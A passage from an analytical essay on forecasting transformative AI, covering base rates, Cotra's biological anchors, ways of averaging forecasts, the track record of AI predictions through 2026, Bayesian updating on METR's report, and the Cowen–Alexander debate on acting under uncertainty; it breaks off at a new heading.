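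Karnofsky was defending a bolder claim than a forecast of transformative AI. He gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, because AI could soon replace humans as the main force in the world and determine the future for billions of years. Only one century can be the most important, and if humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 to choose from, depending on when we start counting humans. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, a century picked at random has less than a one in 10 million chance of being the most important.

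Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random draw. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and if humanity has billions of years ahead, we live close to the beginning. He suggests that a starting probability of about one in 1,000 is more reasonable. Raising that to 15% still takes evidence about 180 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so he accepts a considerable burden of proof.

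A forecast of transformative AI alone requires much less evidence. In 2021 Karnofsky put its chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If we start from Davidson's 8%, 13% and 20% and ignore the small difference between AGI and transformative AI, the required evidence is as follows.

| Date | Davidson's starting point | Karnofsky's estimate | How many times as probable the evidence must be if the forecast is true |
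|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

None of these demands is extraordinary, and a detailed study could plausibly meet them even if it involves a lot of guesswork, which is Karnofsky's main point. Similarly, to raise a starting probability of 1.3% or 2.6% to 5%, the ministry would need evidence that is two to four times as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2031 as if it won't.

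Karnofsky's argument is weakest for near-term forecasts, where the question is most urgent. He concedes that steady economic growth makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. He also relies heavily on research from his own organisation, which he discloses. A critic who thinks the starting probability should be one in 10,000 will demand much better evidence, and Karnofsky can only argue that the critic has chosen the wrong comparison.

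### Biological anchors

Before language models became widely useful, the best-known attempt to use evidence about AI itself was a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She compared training transformative AI with processes in nature to estimate how much computing power it would take, then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Her median estimate was around 2050.

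Davidson borrowed some of the comparisons. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs roughly 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals performed about 10⁴¹ over the course of evolution. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, so the forecast depends mostly on how much weight each one gets. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. By most estimates GPT-4's took more than 10²⁴, but GPT-4 was still far from meeting Davidson's definition of AGI, so computing power on the scale of one human lifetime was not enough with the methods of that time.

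### When informed people disagree

Forecasters have since had much more evidence, but they haven't converged. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that this disagreement is a reason for everyone to spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Someone with a narrow forecast must think that she is right and that almost all the other intelligent, well-informed people who have considered the question are wrong. Ord points out that in a disagreement between equals, the other person is right about half the time. His own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038.

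Many people in the debate have wide probability distributions, even those known for predicting a particular year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 until after 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI known for long timelines, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

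Some of the gap between those two comes from asking about different milestones, but Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often still disagree strongly about timelines. A more serious problem for Ord is that forecasters read each other's work. If ten of them rely on the same graph, their forecasts reflect fewer than ten independent judgements. There is also no neutral way to decide who counts as well-informed.

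Ord wrote before METR's report on Anthropic, which led many people to shorten their timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, among them. Its author, a blogger, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. In the same month, Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing.

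### Averaging a short forecast with a long one

Ord suggests that a mixture of several experts' distributions would be a decent forecast. The invented example below combines the forecasts of two people, one who expects transformative AI soon and one who doesn't. Each number is the chance that it arrives by the end of the year.

| Year | Short forecast | Long forecast | Equal weights | 10% on the short forecast, 90% on the long one |
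|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 60% | 4% | 32% | 10% |
| 2036 | 76% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2041 | 84% | 26% | 55% | 32% |
| 2051 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| 2076 | 94% | 74% | 84% | 76% |

A reader who gives the short forecast a weight of only 10% gets a median of about 2049, just two years earlier than the long forecast's, but her probability of arrival by 2031 is 10% instead of 4%. The short forecast gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2031, and a tenth of that adds 6 percentage points, more than the long forecast contributes. To get below the ministry's 5%, she would have to give the short forecast a weight of less than 2%.

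This simple average is the correct method for someone who thinks that one of the two forecasters is right but doesn't know which. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. For 2031 the odds are 1.5 and 1/24, so their geometric mean is 0.25 and the combined probability is 20% instead of 32%. With 10% of the weight on the short forecast, the combined probability is about 5.6%, barely above the ministry's threshold. One participant in a comment thread on *Dissolving AI Risk* defends the geometric mean of odds as a sensible default for combining estimates of AI risk but grants that there is a reasonable argument for the simple average.

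The choice of averaging method matters most when one forecaster is extremely confident. Suppose the long forecaster gives arrival by 2031 a chance of 0.01%. The simple average with equal weights is still 30%, but the geometric method gives 1.2%. With the geometric method, a single very confident sceptic can remove most of the probability of early arrival, and a sceptic who gives zero removes all of it. That is reasonable only if the sceptic's confidence is justified, and arguments about future technology rarely justify a probability as low as 0.01%.

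### Feelings dressed up as numbers?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster can justify a probability with a reference class or a tested theory. Asteroid experts have both, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither, so they have to rely on their own judgement.

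Those judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to show on the organisers' graph. Few people changed their minds, and their written reasons were mostly speculation about how a disaster might happen.

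A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to trust their estimate for an unprecedented event. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are both perfectly accurate, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. They add that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, which may push the estimates up. They think a democratic government needs something better than a guess, because it has to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them.

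These arguments are strong against fine distinctions between tiny probabilities of extinction but weaker against estimates of when AI will reach a given capability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, in principle, forecasts of clearly defined AI milestones. A forecaster's track record can reveal errors large enough to matter here. If someone gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated milestones, about ten should happen. If the true chance is 2%, only about two will, and the mistake will be obvious. It remains uncertain whether skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to predicting something as large and vague as AI transforming the world.

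Their recommendation is also open to question. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that good policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

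### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who finds "8%" falsely precise could give a range, such as Davidson's 1% to 18%. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. On this view, saying "50%" for both a fair coin toss and a contest between two unknown chess players obscures how much better the evidence about the coin is.

A range of probabilities is enough when every number in it leads to the same choice. If the ministry's break-even point were 0.5%, it should prepare whether the chance is 1% or 18%. But its actual break-even point is 5%, so preparing has an expected loss if the chance is 1% and an expected gain of 2.6 million if it is 18%, and the range doesn't settle the choice. If the ministry considered only the worst expected result, it would make the same choice as someone who put the chance at 1%.

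The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that using a range of probabilities can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a person's range for some event is 10% to 80%. She is offered a bet that wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and then a second bet that wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. Each bet looks good at one end of her range and bad at the other, so her range allows her to refuse both. Yet accepting both would guarantee her a gain of $5, and anyone with a single probability would accept at least one. Defenders of ranges answer that she can accept both if she considers them together, but governments rarely see all their future choices at once.

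Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of debating exact probabilities. They want agencies to prepare contingency plans and agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take weeks without human help. This reduces but doesn't remove the need for a probability today. An agency that waits for such a sign is assuming it will have enough time to act afterwards, and it has to decide how much to spend on plans it may never use.

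Refusing to give a probability doesn't avoid the problem either. If the ministry declines to estimate the chance of early arrival and spends nothing, it acts as it would if it were confident the chance was below 5%. If it then pays for a different project that is worthwhile only when the chance is above 8%, no single probability can justify both decisions, and one of them was probably a mistake.

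But each decision implies only an upper or lower limit on the probability. The ministry only has to judge whether the chance of early arrival is above or below 5%, and people who disagree about whether it is 9% or 14% may still agree that it is above 5%.

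## How good have forecasts of AI progress been?

The best-known forecasts of AI progress were far too optimistic, and sceptics often cite them. Since about 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated progress, at least in how well AI would do on tests.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

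Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places for radiologists. AI had become good at reading many kinds of scan, but that is only part of the job. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis and got the timing wrong. Forecasts of self-driving cars were also too optimistic. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but the company's first service, which opened in 2025, was small and had an employee in each car.

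Failures like these are easy to remember, so a list of them can't show how forecasters do in general. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The predictions differed by decades, so most of them had to be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

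### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes for predicting AI's best score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the best system scored 50%, a level they had not predicted until about 2025. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, admitted that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and on a test of general knowledge. He moved his median date for AGI from 2060 to 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

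AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, and the researchers have predicted some advances too late and others too early. In the first survey, the median respondent expected AI to write a good high-school essay in about ten years. Language models could do it after about seven. The same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in about six years. Ten years later, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil was still predicting that robots would fold laundry at roughly human speed the following year.

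Researchers have also changed their forecasts substantially after being wrong. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

Hardly anyone foresaw AI's recent progress in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of over 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

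Mathematicians may need years to confirm the Navier–Stokes result. In November an Anthropic mathematician announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Zvi Mowshowitz treats the proof as settled in *AI #196* and reports that Anthropic has written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the claim as unverified. If either result holds up, the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late.

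### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six hard problems over two days. In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky used it to test their disagreement about sudden progress. Christiano gave at most an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at one of the olympiads up to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about the same event in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and experts tried to change each other's minds about extinction. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Their median dates were 2035 and 2030, respectively.

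In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems finished one point short of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though they spent up to three days on problems that pupils must solve within hours. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the pupils' time limit. Both scored 35 out of 42 points, the threshold for gold. The olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its system's answers.

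Everyone had considered this outcome unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it the highest probability, about twice Christiano's. The result is therefore one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky over Christiano, and a reader who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much on questions of this kind. It also favours him by about seven to one over the superforecasters, who gave the outcome a 2.3% chance. But about one in 43 events that are correctly given a 2.3% chance will still happen.

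A single lost point would have reversed the result. A stricter question would have reversed it too, because the original proposal for an olympiad challenge required an open-source system that wrote machine-checkable proofs, and neither winner met these requirements. Christiano had also given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and both systems failed to solve it in 2025. The medal doesn't support Yudkowsky's view that AI progress will be abrupt, since an AI had come within a point of gold the year before.

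### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the 18 months before October 2026 with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Some of his comparisons appear below.

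| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
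| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, but AI still came close to the 97% he had expected on FrontierMath in 2030 more than three years early. He blames two mistakes for his underestimates. In early 2025, when nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of gains in low scores as percentage points instead of multiples, so after a rise from 2% to 4% he would have expected 10% to become 12%, when 20% was the better guess.

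Forecasts have erred in both directions. Todd predicted that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which now looks too high, although actual revenue may still fall within the range he gave. *AI 2027*, one of the fastest scenarios anyone had published, overestimated the pace of progress on most measures but underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

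FRI's results support Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters on AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) examines four AI questions from 2022, including the olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across all the tournament's topics, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness seems specific to AI. FRI has also warned that, judging by recent test scores, the median member of its current expert panel is substantially underestimating AI progress.

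The four questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same advances in language models drove the outcomes of all of them. On each question, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If one surprise explains all four outcomes, the evidence is only as strong as a single question. Todd's 18 months have the same problem, because AI stayed on a fast trend and everyone who had expected a slower one was wrong on many questions at once.

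Todd's finding about company leaders also needs care. He suggests that when they predicted something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. That error is small for a short forecast, but at the same ratio, a five-year forecast could take 15 years to come true. The deadlines for their boldest predictions also haven't passed yet. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected AI with the abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%.

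### From test scores to the economy

Forecasters have predicted AI's effects on the wider economy better than its test scores. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. It is therefore risky to assume that a forecaster whose prediction for a mathematics test was three years too late must also be three years too late about transformative AI.

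Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) argue in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that gains on tests may not carry over to practical use, because real problems are messier than exam questions, developers sometimes tune their models to the tests, and people need time to fit AI into their work. At the time, the largest gains had come on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer.

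Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI data that support the same conclusion. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam argues that tests exclude messy work because their designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. However, he had little comparable data from Anthropic, and it was in Anthropic's models that METR found the acceleration.

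But some real-world measures, including revenue, also grew faster than forecasters expected. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a test score because companies and individuals pay for AI that they find useful. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, lists large gains on tests that resemble the work of AI researchers. On one that asks AI to reproduce the results of published research, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On another, which asks AI to make a small language model train faster, Anthropic's best result rose from a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 to a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

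The errors in forecasting test results are therefore good evidence that people may expect the automation of AI research too late, because much of that work resembles the tests. They are weaker evidence about when AI will change medicine or double economic growth, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists may be a better guide to those questions.

### Dates that moved both ways

Few forecasters have published their changes of mind as fully as the AI Futures Project. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2070. By late 2022 it was 2027. His median was 2028 when the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and the end of 2030 by January 2026. Over the same nine months, Eli Lifland's median moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

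Several newspapers reported the change as people who had been sure of 2027 backing down. AI Futures Project objected that it had never been confident of any year, and that the articles had compared its old most likely year with its new median. The median had moved, but by less than that comparison suggested.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reversed direction and moved their dates earlier, because new models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them. The table shows their medians for an "automated coder", AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it.

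| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The dates in the last row come from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their uncertainty remained large, with Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder running from June 2027 to October 2070.

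METR's report on Anthropic came out less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI alone has raised the pace of progress there to about 1.7 times the historical rate, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Even the fastest version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had assigned less than a 4% chance to an effect this large appearing by November.

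All the contributors now think AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

They support the 2027 date with several methods. If the recent pace continues, AI reaches the level of a superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027. Extrapolating the growth in how much Anthropic's staff say AI helps them gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. The earliest date, a median of February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate.

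This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or Anthropic's staff overrate how much AI helps them, several of these dates will be too early for the same reason. The model had also just failed badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion, and until someone finds it, it is hard to know how far to trust a repaired forecast.

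### Forecasts in November 2026

Christiano has also changed his mind. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, an enormous structure that captures most of a star's energy, would exist by 2030. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. The milestones differ, but the new probability is about twice the old one and covers one year instead of seven. Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, but he spoke for himself in the interview. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the lectures in which he sets out his evidence.

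Patel argued in 2025 that AI was further off than many in the industry thought, because models could not learn on the job the way people do. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do so by 2032. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still thinks this weakness limits what current models can do at work, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Erdil has changed his forecasts less. His median for full automation is now 2040, while his earlier median for automating remote work alone was 2045. He gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively over the next three years using roughly the computing power and data companies already have, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

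| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | About a 33% chance of superintelligence within a year |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years |
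| Clark | May 2026 | At least a 60% chance by the end of 2028 that AI can build its own successor with no human involved |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website | July 2026 | Median of October 2032 for the first general AI |
| FRI's expert panel | April–May 2026 | Median of 2050 for AGI |

Differences in definition explain part of this spread. To count as general AI on Metaculus, a system must be able to assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic hands. A second Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, requires no robotics, and its median forecast in July was August 2028. FRI's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

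The panel's median of 2050 also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member considered 80% likely. That implies a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050. When the panel answered, 2050 was 24 years away, which is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be most popular. This is a reason to ask whether the panel's members have a model of how AI will develop or just a feeling that AGI is a few decades off, though it doesn't prove either.

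The Metaculus and FRI forecasts predate METR's report, so they can't show how those groups reacted to it. Erdil and Kokotajlo had both seen it and still disagreed by a factor of about three. Even a planner who accepted Erdil's forecast would put the chance of an intelligence explosion by late 2029 at 10% or more.

### How far should evidence move a forecast?

Suppose someone gives very fast AI progress a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. She then reads a report that was three times as likely to appear when fast progress is coming as when it isn't. Her odds become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. If she had started at 1%, the same report would have raised her probability only to about 3%, so two people can react correctly to the same evidence and still disagree.

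It's easy to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the reader moves to 25% after METR's report, then hears that the AI Futures Project and Christiano have both shortened their timelines. If she treats each announcement as new evidence and triples her odds each time, she goes from 25% to 50% and then to 75%. But both forecasts rely heavily on the report she has already read. She should update further only to the extent that the forecasters know something she doesn't or understand the report better than she does.

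The reader should also lower her probability when alarming news doesn't arrive. Suppose the chance of such a report was 60% if fast progress is coming and 20% if it isn't. If the report had not appeared, her probability should have fallen from 10% to about 5%. Anyone who jumps to 25% at alarming news but stays at 10% when none arrives will drift towards short timelines whether or not fast progress is coming.

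Tadepalli suspects that many people in AI safety do something like this. He calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and describes people posting that METR's findings made them feel physically ill. Some of the evidence he cites, such as OpenAI's survey of its researchers, should move people back towards longer timelines.

The previous year's record is evidence against a general bias of this kind. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, recounts that short timelines became widespread in the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the second half of that year, forecasts moved even later than they had been before those models. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among those who publicly moved their forecasts later, which did some damage to their reputations. Tadepalli may still be right about November 2026, since people can overreact in both directions.

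Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks the bigger mistake came earlier. He writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were catching up on changes they should have made months before. He points out that Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report, and that documents for another of its models implied about 1.7. Someone who believed those figures had little reason to react strongly to 1.9. But a company's claims about itself are weaker evidence than an outside review, even one that relies on the company's data, so it was reasonable to wait for METR before updating fully.

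Lifland's record supports the complaint about slow updating. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median forecast for AGI moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. Forecasters who take full account of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next update, so five moves in the same direction would be unusual. If each move were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five matching would be one in 16. His later moves went in both directions, which looks more consistent with taking full account of the evidence. He attributes one of the earlier moves partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines.

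The two complaints are compatible, because people who react too slowly for a year may then overreact when a single report gets their attention. Mowshowitz takes this view in *AI #194*, where he thinks people have updated too much since METR's report and that only part of the updating made up for their earlier slowness.

He also warns against dismissing these forecasters if 2027 is ordinary. They should lose some credibility, he argues, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, when Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance and others gave him almost none. We can estimate a fair loss by comparing Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts. If we take their probabilities of an intelligence explosion by late 2029 as 15% and 50%, three years without one would favour Erdil by 1.7 to 1, while an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 3.3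 to 1. If AI companies deliberately slow down in the meantime, three years without an explosion would be much weaker evidence about who was right, because Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that they don't.

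## Is it worse to dismiss the possibility or to take it too seriously?

If a government dismisses the possibility of dramatic AI progress and it happens anyway, the government will be unprepared. Preparing for progress that never comes wastes money, and may do more damage if the government also bans useful technology or gives officials powers that they later abuse. People who think dismissal is the worse mistake often conflate the claim that it takes more evidence to justify with the claim that it does more harm if it is wrong.

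### Evidence and cost

Suppose that a 2% chance of transformative AI within five years would be enough to justify some preparation. A person could then support preparing while thinking it very unlikely, but dismissing the possibility would require more than 98% confidence that it won't happen. To go from 10% to below 2%, someone would need evidence that is more than five times as likely to appear if transformative AI won't arrive within five years as if it will.

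This asymmetry in the evidence exists only because the threshold for preparing is so low. If preparing made sense only above 50%, both sides would need the same degree of confidence. The asymmetry also depends on a person's initial estimate, since Davidson's estimate of a 1.3% chance of arrival by the end of 2031 is already below 2%.

Preparing requires less evidence when failing to prepare would do much more harm than preparing for nothing. This is often the case. A ministry that trains staff for an emergency that never comes can give them other work, but a ministry without trained staff when the emergency begins can't go back and train them. Some preparations, however, are hard to undo, especially laws and institutions that people come to depend on.

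### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

The best-known argument about how to respond to this kind of uncertainty took place in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The economist and blogger Tyler Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied. They were arguing about existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity, not about how fast AI would improve. Cowen expected AI to transform the world. But people use the same reasoning when they argue about timelines.

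Cowen points out that nobody foresaw the effects of printing when it began. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose it. He concludes that we should be radically agnostic about AI and consider every specific scenario, including extinction, unlikely.

He also thinks that long arguments about AI make people too pessimistic. People can easily describe how everything might be destroyed but struggle to describe how a transformed society would hold together, so disaster seems more likely to them the longer they talk.

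Critics ask Cowen whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Most living Americans have known only American dominance and fairly slow technological change, and he expects that period to end whatever anyone does about AI. He argues that slowing AI down would mean going through the upheaval without AI's benefits, and perhaps with China in the lead. Even if extinction isn't improbable, uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse AI as long as refusing it is about as uncertain as accepting it.

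Cowen supports some preparation, including research on alignment, which aims to make AI do what people intend. He has funded some of this research.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that nobody knows what will happen, so everything will be fine. He writes that people made this mistake about AI timelines for years, and then AI moved faster than most of them expected. If nobody has any idea when something will happen, it may well happen soon.

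Alexander tries three ways of reconstructing Cowen's argument and rejects them all. Cowen might be relying on a base rate, since almost nothing that happens kills all of humanity. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody has a base rate for that, and nobody would conclude that the ship is harmless. For AI, we could count about a hundred major inventions, none of which killed everyone, and get a risk near 0%. Or we could count about a dozen times when a more intelligent species replaced its human-like ancestors and get a risk near 100%. (The second count is doubtful, because palaeontologists often don't know why the earlier species died out.)

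Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, so its probability is about 1%. But the scenarios on a list need not be equally likely, or even equally specific. We could also list many possibilities for the aliens on the starship, such as that they are missionaries, scientists or long dead, but a longer list wouldn't make the starship any safer.

The last possibility is that Cowen treats anything unproven as false. Alexander compares this to the start of the Covid pandemic, when doctors found no study showing that the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public to relax, even though nobody had shown that it didn't.

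These replies answer the claim that uncertainty makes extinction unlikely, but they don't address Cowen's claim that there is no safe alternative. Alexander's only response to that is a joke about how good American society is at strangling innovation. Someone who accepted his 33% estimate of extinction risk would still need to know whether slowing AI down is possible and whether it would reduce the risk.

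Alexander's own rule for dealing with ignorance is also weak. He writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. But if someone who knows nothing about when transformative AI will arrive gives 50% to each of 2027–2031, 2032–2036 and 2037–2041, her probabilities add up to 150%, even though it can arrive in at most one of these periods. Alexander criticizes dividing probability equally among a hundred listed futures, but his rule makes the same mistake by dividing it equally between "true" and "false".

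Alexander's argument is stronger when he asks Cowen for a number. Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility", which could mean 1%, 10% or even Alexander's own 33%. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any of these figures, so whoever proposes one has to give reasons for it.

Some people think concern about AI doesn't require a probability estimate. According to *Simple argument that AI poses danger*, AI will probably change every aspect of life very quickly, and rapid change is hard to steer when powerful groups want different things, so the result could be terrible for humanity. Someone can accept this argument without taking a position on whether any particular disaster will happen. But the argument shows only that a terrible result is possible, which isn't enough to determine which precautions are worth taking.

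### A threshold for action

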